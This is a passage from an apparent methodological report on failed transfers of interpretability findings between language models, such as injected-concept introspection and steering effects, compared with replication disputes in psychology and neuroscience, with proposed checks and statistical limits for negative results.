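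An earlier version of their paper treated the gap in detection between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. They withdrew this claim after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered detection, so prompt length had caused much of the gap.

A test without a yes-or-no question avoids most of these difficulties. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the small Llama 3.1 8B names the injected concept 20% of the time under Anthropic's procedure, the same rate as Opus. In that study, part of the yes-or-no effect was a general shift towards "yes". But as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) points out, the effect persisted in a harder version with ten sentences, where a bias towards "yes" cannot help a model identify which sentence the researcher altered.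 The mechanistic study uses the same idea in its own task, which has ten position labels and counts only the first token of the answer.

Even a clean result here can leave disagreement about whether to call it introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections, but finds that three open models could not distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. It suggests that the models may just be sensitive to anything irregular. In reply, the mechanistic study counts detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change, does not rely on the model's own output, and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. More trials will not resolve this disagreement, because the two papers accept much the same effect but define introspection differently.

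### What is known about open models and about Claude

The basic effect is no longer in serious doubt for open models. Several post-trained models report an injection far more often when there is one, with few or no false alarms. Gemma-3-27B also names concepts that weren't used to choose its settings. It is still unclear how much of this comes from recognising the concept and how much from reacting to being disturbed. Most of the tests that bear on this question have not been published for Claude.

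| Test | Open models | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | Many models become less certain | No more "yes" answers; probabilities not reported |
| Asking about the wrong concept | "Yes" about as often as for the right one | Not reported |
| Asking about another model | "Yes" as often at many layers | Not reported |
| Switching off steering before the answer | In Qwen3-235B, detection stays and naming falls at later layers | Not reported for the detection question |

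Two of Lindsey's other experiments come close to the last test. In one, Lindsey injected a concept only while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models named the concept and copied the sentence correctly more often than chance. In the other, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept "bread" before the word appeared, the model tended to call the word intentional, but injecting the concept afterwards had no similar effect.

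So injected concepts can influence Claude's answers after the steering has stopped. But neither experiment required the model to detect anything unusual, and that detection was the surprising part of the original finding.

The most informative next test would probably be to ask Claude about a different concept from the one injected, and only Anthropic can run it. If Claude said "yes" to "oceans" much more often when the injected vector was for "oceans" than when it was for "masquerades", it would have an ability that the 14 open models did not show under the same test. If it said "yes" just as often with either vector, the 20% would look much more like what researchers have already found in open models.

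## How psychology and neuroscience argued over failed replications

Psychologists have offered much the same explanations for failed replications and have tested some of them on thousands of people. Neuroscientists often look in one species for something first found in another, which is closer to a transfer attempt than a psychology replication is.

### One hundred studies, repeated

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies from three journals. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the replications' effects were on average half as large.

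It is tempting to conclude that nearly two thirds of the findings were false, but the numbers don't require that. Suppose every effect was real and exactly half as large as published. The replications had enough participants to give a significant result about 92% of the time if the published effects were correct. To be significant, a result has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a 92% chance means an expected result of about 3.37 standard errors. Half of that is 1.68, and the chance of a significant result falls to

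$$P(Z > 1.96 - 1.68) = 0.39$$

where $Z$ is normally distributed noise. This is close to the observed 36%, without a single false finding.

Vu (2023) proves that the usual way of choosing sample sizes makes replication rates fall below their target, even if the original effects aren't inflated on average and nobody has selected or manipulated the results. Replicators base the sample size on the original estimate, which is noisy. An overestimate reduces the replication's power (the chance of detecting a real effect) by more than an equally large underestimate increases it.

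Still, the effects probably did not all shrink by half. When Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science studies in 2018, the effects averaged 75% of the original size in the 13 successful replications and close to zero in the other eight. That looks more like a mixture of somewhat exaggerated effects and effects that hardly exist.

The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, repeated 274 claims from 164 papers and judged the results in 13 ways. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75%, and was 49% by the usual criterion of a significant result in the same direction as the original. The median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

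### Unfaithful protocols

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, blamed many of the failures on the replicators' methods, the problem this report earlier called a method mismatch. One original study had measured Americans' attitudes towards African-Americans, and the replicators ran it on Italians. Another had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. A third had mailed Koreans a charity appeal, and the replicators sent 771,408 emails to people worldwide. Hardly anyone donated, whichever version of the appeal they received, so the experiment could not have shown a difference between them.

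To estimate how much such differences matter, Gilbert and colleagues used the first Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories had repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the original and found that, overall, only 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell within its confidence interval. So even if all 100 original effects were real, they argued, only about two thirds of the replications should have succeeded by this measure. The observed success rate was 47%.

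Their most striking figure came from asking whether the original authors had endorsed the replication plan, which the Collaboration had recorded before each replication. Replications succeeded in 59.7% of cases where the original authors had endorsed the plan and 15.4% where they had not.

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) defended the project in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. They pointed out that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six differences that Gilbert and colleagues listed, and that the study on Italians had replicated. Of the authors who had not endorsed a plan, 18 had never answered and only 11 had raised concerns. Authors who doubted their own result might also be less willing to endorse a replication, which would produce the same gap between 59.7% and 15.4%.

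They also objected to the comparison with Many Labs. When two laboratories there disagreed, the second result was larger about as often as it was smaller, whereas 83% of the Collaboration's replications found a smaller effect than the original. This is evidence against the explanation that differences in method pushed results up and down at random. It is weaker evidence against poor protocols in general, because a badly chosen task is more likely to weaken an effect than to strengthen it. The smaller effects could therefore come from either poor protocols or exaggerated original results.

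Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings, but that neither was yet warranted. Gilbert, King and colleagues, in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, welcomed this as agreement that the project gave no grounds for pessimism. More argument about the same 100 replications was unlikely to settle the dispute. Anderson and colleagues had instead proposed an experiment in which researchers would revise the disputed protocols until they won approval and then run them.

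### Revised protocols in Many Labs 5

In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) ran that experiment on 10 of the 11 studies whose original authors had raised concerns. For each study they prepared the Collaboration's old protocol and a revised one. The original authors or other experts reviewed the revision, and it was changed further until the journal's editor accepted it. Several laboratories then ran the protocols, and in half the studies they randomly assigned participants to one of the two. In total, 13,955 people took part, and the median sample per study was about 1,280, compared with 76 in the originals.

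Running the old protocols again was a good idea because it helped distinguish between two explanations for the failed replications. If the Collaboration had tested too few people, both the old and revised protocols should now succeed, whereas if its protocols were bad, only the revised ones should.

The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 in replications with the old protocols and 0.05 in those with the revised ones. Across all the sites, revising the protocols raised the effect by an average of 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.04. Two revised protocols gave significant results in the predicted direction and no old protocol did, but those two effects were about a quarter and a third of their original size.

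Four of the ten studies were among the six that Gilbert and colleagues had singled out, so the complaints about those four can be checked one at a time.

| Complaint about the 2015 replication | Change in the revised protocol | Original | 2015 | Old protocol, rerun | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italians instead of Americans | Run in the United States | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
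| People who had never been to college imagined a professor calling on them | Students at elite universities | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| A honeymoon instead of military service | A student whose roommate asks them to move out | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Older children and an easier task | Three-year-olds and a larger screen | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Revising the protocol clearly helped only in the honeymoon study ($p = 0.012$), and with ten comparisons that result could be due to chance. When the study on race was rerun in the United States, the effect was in the opposite direction from the original, although the confidence interval (−0.44 to 0.15) includes zero. All four complaints had sounded reasonable, and someone who read only the descriptions of the protocols would probably have accepted them as explanations for the failed replications.

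The project can't show that protocols never matter, because these ten effects may mostly be tiny or absent, and no protocol will produce an effect that doesn't exist. Both protocols may also have lacked something essential that no reviewer thought to mention. Ebersole and colleagues attribute the gap to factors other than the expertise that peer review can communicate. But the original authors had named specific faults before anyone collected the 2015 data, and correcting those faults left nearly all of the gap in place.

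### Hidden moderators

A *moderator* is anything that changes the size of an effect, such as the participants' age or country. It is *hidden* if nobody recognised it when planning the replication. In 2016 Van Bavel and colleagues had people rate how likely each of the 100 original findings was to depend on context, such as time, place or culture. Findings rated more likely to depend on context had replicated less often ($r = -0.23$).

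In *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar points out that the 100 studies came from two fields. Social psychology had higher context ratings than cognitive psychology and a lower replication rate (28% against 53%), so any other difference between the fields could produce the correlation between context ratings and replication. Inbar compares this to finding that people with beards are taller on average, which is true only because men are taller and grow beards. The correlation was −0.08 within social psychology and −0.04 within cognitive psychology.

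Inbar's reply removes most of the evidence for the link but doesn't show that there is no link. With 57 social-psychology studies, a correlation of −0.08 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.18, which includes Van Bavel and colleagues' −0.23. As Inbar says, cognitive findings may replicate better because they depend less on context. The data can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as cognitive psychology's more frequent use of experiments that test each person under every condition.

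*Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* tested another prediction. Some original papers had already repeated their main effect under altered conditions. If hidden moderators caused the later failures, these effects should have replicated more often than others. In social psychology they did not, and in cognitive psychology the evidence was inconclusive. The paper instead attributes the failures to questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. However, the test is weakened because experiments in one paper usually share a laboratory, a city and a year, so many possible moderators would not have varied between them.

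The most direct test is to run one protocol in many places. *Many Labs 2* did this in 2018 for 28 findings, with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. It tested each finding in about half of the samples. Fifteen findings (54%) replicated by the usual criterion. The median effect was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

If hidden moderators caused the drop, some sites should have found the full effect and others nothing. An average of 0.15 could come about if a quarter of the sites had an effect of 0.60 and the rest had none. The standard deviation between sites would then be

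$$0.60\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.26$$

which is larger than the average itself. *Many Labs 2* found nothing like this for most of the failures. Results varied significantly between sites for 11 of the 28 findings, but these were mostly the ones with the largest effects. Among the effects close to zero, only one varied significantly. Whether people took part in a laboratory or online hardly mattered, and neither did whether their culture was "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). *Kinds of Replication* describes a wider analysis of 68 effects from projects of this kind, most of which varied little or not at all.

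Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) object to this reading in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*. They say the claim was that particular effects depend on particular conditions the theory picks out, and that few people claimed *any* change of context matters. *Many Labs 2* varied whatever happened to differ between its sites. *A Problem in Theory and More* argues that problems in the project's theory and design limit what it can show about culture, and that reanalysing the data only partly helps. The project would also have missed a moderator that was absent from every site. If an effect depended on some feature of American life in the 1980s, for instance, none of the 125 samples would show the effect. So *Many Labs 2* makes it unlikely that ordinary differences between places explain most of the failures, but a specific moderator could still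 explain an individual failure.

The blog Replication Index raises a different problem for the hidden-moderator account. If small changes in context can make an effect disappear, original experiments should often fail too, because the researchers could not have known the right conditions in advance. Yet more than 90% of published results in psychology are positive. The original researchers may have run pilot studies until they found conditions that worked, but then the published paper leaves out that search, and the replicators face the same tuning asymmetry as a team that knows only the steering strength that worked.

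### Context as part of the subject

The philosopher Uljana Feest, in *What Is the Replication Crisis a Crisis Of?*, objects to how both sides treat context. Critics treat appeals to context as excuses, while defenders use them to protect an effect they still describe as stable. Feest argues that human thought and behaviour are sensitive to context, so finding out how they vary is central to psychologists' work. On this view, "does it replicate?" is often too crude a question, and a failed replication can be a starting point for investigating the conditions under which an effect occurs.

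This seems right about what psychologists should study, but it doesn't justify assuming that context caused a given failure. *Context Dependency as a Predictor of Replicability* (Schwabe, 2021) distinguishes features of the context that only affect how well an experiment measures or manipulates something from features that limit the theory itself. If a word list primes the idea of effort in English but its German translation doesn't, the translation is bad and the theory is unaffected. If people in one country really don't respond to that idea, the theory has to be restricted. For AI models, the first would be a method mismatch and the second a model difference. A second team that reports only "context matters" has not said which of these it means.

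Researchers can also sometimes predict a moderator from theory before a replication fails. *Replication Requires Psychological Rather than Statistical Hypotheses* argues that this was possible for a disputed claim that moving their eyes from side to side helps people recall words. A failed replication had left out variables that researchers could have identified as important from prominent theories. A moderator that someone could have predicted is more credible than one first proposed in response to a failure, though it still needs its own test.

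### Replicators have choices too

Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien write mainly about the freedom that replicators have. In 2011, Bryan and other colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote if a survey just before an election asked them about "being a voter" instead of about "voting". Their idea was that the noun makes voting a chance to be a certain kind of person. They ran the experiments the day before and on the morning of two prominent elections. In the larger experiment, turnout was 10.9 percentage points higher with the noun wording.

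Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. But they ran it before primary elections in August, nearly half of which had only one candidate. Bryan and colleagues replied that few people would take pride in voting in such elections. Gerber and colleagues doubted this, but later ran a second test with 3,078 people before four higher-profile elections and again reported no effect.

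Bryan and colleagues reanalyzed the second test. Gerber and colleagues had adjusted for 95 variables, including whether each person had voted in 15 earlier elections and how that record interacted with the state. Many of these variables were so closely related that about 7% of participants had an undue influence on the estimate. In the unadjusted data from only the day before the election, the noun raised turnout by 5.8 percentage points.

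To avoid replacing one favoured analysis with another, Bryan and colleagues ran every analysis they considered reasonable, a method called a *specification curve*. Of these 270 analyses, 51% gave a significant increase, and the median estimate was 3.6 points. They then added the choices Gerber and colleagues had made, which brought the total to 1,200 analyses. Of these, 42% were significant, and the median estimate was 2.9 points. In every subset of days, the analyses with Gerber and colleagues' exact adjustments gave much lower estimates than any others.

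This is good evidence that the published failure depended on an unusual analysis, but weaker evidence that the effect is real. The 1,200 analyses all reuse the same 3,078 people, so they aren't 1,200 independent tests. Bryan and colleagues also used one-sided tests, and the 5.8-point result's $p$ of 0.036 would be 0.07 in a two-sided test. They found the effect strongest one or two days before the election, but they identified that window in the same data. They acknowledge that they are not impartial, since the original finding was Bryan's. The journal later attached a correction to the paper.

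*P-hacking* means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Bryan and colleagues accused replicators of "null hacking", which means trying analyses until one gives a non-significant result. Replication Index's *Christopher J. Bryan claims replicators p-hack to get non-significant results* (2019) argued that the original study had the same problem. Both practices can happen without bad motives, because researchers may stop checking once an analysis gives the result they expect.

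Bryan and colleagues warn that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, doesn't solve this, because researchers can preregister an analysis that is too insensitive to find much. The same could happen in interpretability, where more than half of Mahale's analyses of GPT-2 small found no circuit. A team could choose one of those analyses in advance, apply it to a new model exactly as planned, and report a failure that provides very little evidence about either model.

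### New neurons in the adult brain

In 1965 Joseph Altman and Gopal Das reported that adult rats grow new neurons in the *dentate gyrus*, part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They had injected rats with a radioactive building block of DNA, which dividing cells take up, and later found it in cells that looked like neurons. Later work confirmed the finding in rats and mice, and many neuroscientists came to see new neurons as important for learning and mood in people as well.

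Researchers can't inject healthy people with such a label and then examine their brains. In 1998 Eriksson and colleagues instead studied five cancer patients who had received a similar label to track their tumours. After the patients died, the team found labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus. In 2013 Spalding and colleagues dated the DNA of neurons using carbon-14, which nuclear bomb tests had added to the atmosphere in known amounts. They estimated that each hippocampus gains about 700 new neurons a day.

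Most other studies have looked for young neurons in tissue from people who have died. They stain the tissue with antibodies that stick to proteins found in these neurons, mainly doublecortin. In March 2018 Sorrells and colleagues reported results for samples from before birth to old age. Young neurons were plentiful around birth and fell sharply in the first year, and only a few isolated cells were present at ages 7 and 13. They found none in 17 adults examined after death or in 12 who had had surgery for epilepsy, so a finding from rodents had apparently failed to transfer to humans.

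A month later, Boldrini and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They examined the hippocampi of 28 people aged 14 to 79 and found thousands of immature neurons at every age, with little decline. Sorrells and colleagues thought many of the stained cells had the wrong shape for young neurons, which would make the positive result an artifact. Their critics suspected that the preservation method, or a delay in preserving the tissue, had removed the signal from the Sorrells samples, which would be a method mismatch.

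Moreno-Jiménez and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2019. Laboratories preserve tissue in a fixative such as formaldehyde, which links proteins together. If the tissue stays there too long, the links can hide the part of doublecortin that the antibody recognises. Moreno-Jiménez and colleagues fixed human tissue for different lengths of time and found that the stained cells became harder to detect the longer the tissue was fixed. With short fixation and careful preparation, they found thousands of immature neurons in 13 people aged 43 to 87 who had no neurological disease. Brain banks often keep tissue in fixative for months, so the same brain could give a positive or a negative result depending on how a laboratory had stored it.

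That shows that fixation *can* remove the signal, but not that it did so in Sorrells and colleagues' samples. They had a good reply, because their procedure had found plenty of young neurons in infants. But a positive control with a very strong signal can pass under conditions that would hide a weak one. As an invented example, suppose a slice of infant tissue contains 1,000 young neurons, a slice of adult tissue contains 5, and poor preservation hides 98% of the young neurons in each. About 20 would still be visible in the infant slice, and usually none in the adult slice.

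Researchers also disagreed about what the stain means. Human neurons may mature slowly, so a cell that still makes doublecortin could be years old. Finding immature neurons in adults therefore doesn't prove that adults are producing new neurons. To show that, researchers needed to find the dividing cells that give rise to neurons, which had been very hard to detect.

In 2025 Dumitru and colleagues, including several of the people behind the carbon-14 study, reported finding dividing precursors of neurons in adults. They measured which genes were active in single cell nuclei, rather than staining for one or two proteins, in people from newborns to those in their seventies. They identified all the stages of development from dividing cell to neuron in young children and trained an algorithm to recognise them. To find the rare dividing cells in adults, they picked out nuclei containing Ki67,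 a protein that cells make when they divide. The algorithm identified precursors of neurons among these, and further measurements showed that such cells were present in the dentate gyrus. Their number varied widely between adults, some of whom had hardly any.

Sorting matters because a search through unsorted nuclei can easily miss such a rare cell. If one nucleus in 50,000 belonged to a dividing precursor, a study of 30,000 random nuclei would have a 55% chance of finding none. The steering searches had the same problem with settings.

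The broad finding from rodents probably holds in humans, and the strongest reading of Sorrells and colleagues' result, that new neurons stop forming after childhood, is probably wrong. But the species may still differ greatly in how many neurons they add, and nobody knows how many of these precursors become working neurons. Researchers needed seven years, and a method that didn't depend on doublecortin, to move from asking whether adult humans form new neurons to asking how many.

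### Grid cells in bats

A shorter dispute concerned how animals keep track of where they are. *Grid cells* are neurons that fire whenever an animal reaches any of many points arranged in a triangular grid. In rats, they usually fire in time with the *theta rhythm*, a wave of brain activity that repeats several times a second while the animal moves. According to some theories, interference between such waves produces the grid, so the grid would need the rhythm.

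In 2011 Yartsev, Witter and Ulanovsky found grid cells in Egyptian fruit bats crawling around a box. The grids looked much like those in rats, but the theta rhythm came only in short, occasional bursts, and the cells didn't fire in time with it. If these results were right, the grid pattern had transferred from rats to bats but its link to theta had not, and grids could not depend on a continuous rhythm.

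Barry and colleagues objected in 2012 that the bats' cells fired too seldom for anyone to see a rhythm. To detect one, researchers look at the intervals between pairs of spikes (single firings of a neuron). If a recording keeps only a fraction $q$ of its spikes, the share of pairs left is about

$$q^2$$

so a cell that fires a quarter as often provides only a sixteenth as many pairs. A real rhythm could disappear in the noise.

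Researchers can test this objection on rats, which are known to have the rhythm. They randomly delete spikes from the rat recordings until these are as sparse as the bat recordings, then run the same analysis. If the rhythm is no longer detectable in the rats, failing to detect it in bats means little, but if it is still detectable, the bats really are different. Both sides made comparisons of this kind and still disagreed. Barry and colleagues held that the bat data were too sparse to rule out a rhythm, while Yartsev and colleagues replied that the rhythm was still visible in rat data made equally sparse.

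In 2013 Heys and colleagues provided further evidence that did not rely on spikes from moving animals. They recorded from single neurons in brain slices from the same region in rats and bats. The rat neurons, but not the bat neurons, responded most strongly to inputs at theta frequency. This supports a real difference between the species, though neurons in a slice may behave differently from neurons in a crawling bat.

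An interpretability team can subsample its data in the same way. The LessWrong post tested Llama 405B on two concepts and found no evidence that it detected injected thoughts. A team could repeatedly draw two concepts at random from the 500 that Macar and colleagues tested on Gemma-3-27B, apply the post's number of trials and scoring rule, and count how often the effect disappears in Gemma too.

### What changes when the subject is an AI model

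Many of the psychologists' disputes could not arise over a model with public weights, because anyone can reload the model exactly as it was before the last experiment. Researchers cannot survey voters again as they were on the day before the 2008 election. Ebersole and colleagues had to give their two protocols to different people and rely on the groups being alike, whereas an interpretability team can run both procedures on the same model with the same prompts.

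Interpretability researchers can also change a suspected moderator directly. Macar and colleagues could repeat a model's preference training with one thing changed at a time. Van Bavel and colleagues could only have people rate how much a finding depended on context, and the correlation they found was confounded by the difference between two fields. The excuse that "the other model was post-trained differently" is therefore easier to test than "the participants were from another culture", at least when the training data and code are public.

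Models are worse subjects in another respect, because there are so few of them. *Many Labs 2* had 125 samples of people. Most transfer attempts use fewer than ten models, often from two or three families. If a finding holds in all $k$ models of a random sample, one can say with 95% confidence that it holds in more than

$$0.05^{1/k}$$

of the models they came from. For 125 models this is 98%, but for five it is only 55%. Even that is optimistic, since developers train their models on much of the same text and copy each other's designs. Ten thousand prompts to one model make the estimate for that model very precise, but they add nothing to the number of models. The calculation also assumes that somebody chose the models at random, when in practice people test the ones that are free to download and fit on their hardware.

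It is also harder to say what counts as repeating a procedure in interpretability than in psychology. Gerber and colleagues could ask new people the question about "being a voter" word for word, and the argument was about the election during which they asked it. An instruction such as "add this vector at layer 20 with strength 8" can't be applied as literally to another model. As Ebersole and colleagues note, calling something a replication assumes that the remaining differences don't matter for the effect. Psychologists have long experience of which differences between people tend to matter, but interpretability researchers have little comparable experience with layers, dictionaries and steering strengths. Two careful teams may therefore disagree about whether they ran the same experiment.

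## Checks that tell the explanations apart

After a failed transfer, a team can run more checks on the target model, the original model or models in between. The table lists seven checks and shows which result of each would make each explanation more likely. A dash means the check has little bearing on that explanation.

| Check | Artifact | Model difference | Method mismatch | Tuning asymmetry |
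|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the transfer code on the original model | No effect | Effect appears | No effect | No effect |
| 2. Look for an established finding in the target model | Found | Found | Missed | – |
| 3. Plant a known effect in the target model | Recovered | Recovered | Missed | Recovered only after more search |
| 4. Repeat the original on a random or shuffled network | Effect appears | No effect | No effect | No effect |
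| 5. Search both models equally | Still no effect | Still no effect | Still no effect | Effect appears |
| 6. Change one thing at a time along a series of models | Missing even in close relatives | Disappears at one step | Positive control disappears too | – |
| 7. Work out the smallest effect the test could detect | Smaller than the expected effect | Smaller than the expected effect | Larger than the expected effect | Larger than the expected effect |

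The checks in rows 2, 3, 5 and 7 only improve the test of the target model, so in each row the same result favours both an artifact and a model difference.

### The new code on the original model

If the original model is open, the second team can start by running its own code on that model. FORRT's *Handbook for Reproduction and Replication Studies* similarly advises researchers in other fields to reproduce a result before replicating it, and to try a close replication before a looser one.

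If the code finds the copying head in the original model, the code can detect at least one such head. If it finds nothing, the team has no reason yet to attribute the failed transfer to the target model. The code may contain an error, or the original result may depend on a detail that the team did not copy.

Jacopin ran this check on the rhyme vectors of Maar and colleagues. With their prompts and settings, steering cut the share of rhyming lines in Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30%, consistent with their report. A mistake in copying their method is therefore unlikely to explain the opposite effect in Gemma, although the Llama result is based on only six lines that stopped rhyming.

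A team needs to know how much the original result varies between runs before it can call a lower score a failure. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that running the same code on a different GPU changed several scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Jacopin's work, a change in the surrounding software moved one of the main probabilities from 0.777 to 0.687, even though the weights were identical.

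Success on the original model does not show that the finding is real, because both teams may be making the same mistake. Uygun-Tunc's *What is an informative replication?* gives the example of N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903. Many other French researchers confirmed it. They all judged by eye whether a dimly lit thread had become brighter, and they saw what they expected. The physicist Robert Wood exposed the error when he secretly removed a prism that the effect was supposed to depend on and the observers still reported N-rays.

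### Effects known to be present

A positive control on the target model shows whether the procedure can detect anything there. For the copying head, the team could use the same ablations to look for a previous-token head, if other evidence already shows that the model has one.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a test that failed such a control. The test measured whether the direction linked to refusing a request in the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies within a space spanned by three directions for moral content. A score near 0 would normally mean that it does not. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson scored moral directions that obviously belonged in that space, leaving each one out of the set before testing it. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, but 5% of random directions scored above 0.557, so even the moral directions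 did not stand out from random ones.

The cause was the position in the text. At the token just before the model's answer, the activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, although the list has thousands of numbers. A typical random direction in 14.7 dimensions has a score of about

$$\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$$

against a space of three dimensions, the same as the moral directions. A low score for refusal would have looked like a clear negative result and meant nothing.

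A control that works in one model also has to be repeated in the next. Reblitz-Richardson found that 5% of random directions scored above 0.92 on a version of this test in Qwen2.5-7B, while the same cutoff in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.36. A single activation dimension in Qwen accounted for 59% of the variance, and nearly all the random directions lined up with it. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, an ablation test detected a known effect between 7% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and layer. At 7%, the test misses a real effect with probability 0.93. If it also detects nothing with probability 0.95 when the effect is absent, a negative result is almost no evidence about whether the effect is there.

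The known effect should also be about as weak as the disputed one. Otherwise the control can pass even though the method misses the disputed effect, as may have happened when infant brain tissue served as the control in the dispute over new neurons. Reblitz-Richardson recommends a ladder of controls instead of a single one.

When no established effect of the right kind exists, the team has to create one. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report injected concepts, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. In Llama 3 70B, detection rose from 1.7% to 86.9%, and the model named the right concept 68.5% of the time, with no false alarms. They injected the vectors about two thirds of the way up, roughly the relative depth of the main LessWrong test on Llama 405B. So a vector injected there can leave a trace that a Llama model can report.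 This makes a blocked signal a less likely explanation for the zero in the larger model, though a bug in the injection code would still explain it.

Training can also create an ability that has little to do with the one in dispute. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that fine-tuning in general may install a mechanism for one task without revealing a general capacity. Rivera and Africa's results fit that concern. Their trained Gemma model detected vectors that pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, but it detected vectors from three quite different methods only 1% to 9% of the time.

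A planted effect may also be unusually easy or hard to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the interpretability of a planted trait depends strongly on how researchers trained it into the model. A team that plants an effect in only one way could therefore misjudge how well its procedure works.

A useful way to weaken the planted effect is to multiply the changes that training made to the model by a factor between 0 and 1, as Rivera and Africa did with Gemma 2 9B.

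| Share of the trained change kept | Injections detected | Score on school mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the model before training) | 0% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 66.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 33.2% |
| 1 | 95% | 13.0% |

A team could lower this factor until its own procedure no longer found the planted effect, which would show how weak an effect the procedure can detect. The weaker versions are also better because, as the last column shows, full-strength training damaged the model so badly that it is hardly the same target model.

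### Networks with nothing to find

Repeating the original experiment on a random network is like Wood's removal of the prism from Blondlot's N-ray apparatus, because both tests take away the supposed cause of the effect. If the effect persists, the method is producing it.

Jacopin also applied the rhyme-steering procedure to a Gemma model with random weights and to one with its trained weights shuffled. The largest increase in the injected word's probability was almost ten-million-fold in the trained model, 3.5-fold with random weights, and 99-fold with shuffled weights. An effect as large as the trained model's therefore depends on something the model has learned.

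Méloux and colleagues list other baselines, such as randomising only one block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training, and ask researchers to report which one they chose. The choice matters because an effect absent from a random network may already be present in an early checkpoint. If so, the effect cannot explain an ability the model acquired later.

This check mostly detects artifacts of the method. A head that scored high by luck on one set of prompts will probably not score high in a random network, so a lucky finding would still pass. To detect luck, the original team has to test the same head again on new prompts. For findings like the copying head, random heads in the trained model are still the better baseline.

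### Equal searches and a series of models

To test whether unequal tuning explains the failure, the second team extends its search to match the original team's, publishes curves for both models showing the expected best result against the number of settings tried, and tests its best setting once on new prompts. If the effect appears, the earlier failure came from too little search. If it doesn't, the effect may still lie outside the range both teams searched.

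Trying several models also raises the chance of an accidental success. When Bai and colleagues had AI agents test whether findings generalise, each agent could make up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of succeeding by accident, the chance of at least one accidental success in three attempts is 14%. Researchers who report that a finding transfers should therefore state how many models they tried.

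If the effect is still missing after the team has searched the target model as thoroughly as the original, testing a series of models can help locate the difference. The team starts with a close relative of the original, such as a version trained with another random seed, and moves towards the target by changing the size, the data or the stage of training one at a time. If the effect disappears when only the seed changes, it was never a stable property of that kind of model. If it disappears only at a particular stage of training, something in that stage probably removed it.

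Macar and colleagues traced the detection of injected concepts in OLMo to preference training. The supervised stage before it wasn't necessary, because applying preference training directly to the base model still gave a detection rate 8.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate. Leaving out any one subject area of the training data also made little difference, with the gap between the two rates staying between 8.3 and 14.2 points. These results rule out a missing supervised stage, or any one missing subject area, as the explanation for a failed transfer.

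The copying head would be a good candidate for the same check. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. If the target model was trained for longer than the original, its copying head might have mattered once and faded later. Testing the head at earlier checkpoints of the target model would show whether this happened.

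The method can also stop working partway through the series, so the positive control has to be repeated at every step. Reblitz-Richardson reports an apparent difference between two models that arose because one model's answer was already fixed before the layer being measured. Measuring both models at the same relative depth would not have helped, because the comparison has to account for where each model's answer becomes fixed.

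### What 0 out of 400 rules out

The earlier limit on the share of settings that work applies to repeated trials too. If $n$ independent trials all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the 400 failures in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%.

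That limit applies only to the main test's settings, which were all at layer 84, so it does not conflict with the successes Lederman and Mahowald found in the same model at layer 30.

Even at layer 84, the limit applies to the average over 20 combinations of concept, strength and prompt, each with 20 trials. For any one combination, 20 failures rule out only success rates above 14%. If Llama succeeded 10% of the time at one combination and never at the others, the whole experiment would still have had a 12% chance of producing no successes. The limit is even weaker for concepts in general. If two randomly chosen concepts both failed, that would show only that fewer than 78% of concepts work, however many trials each concept had.

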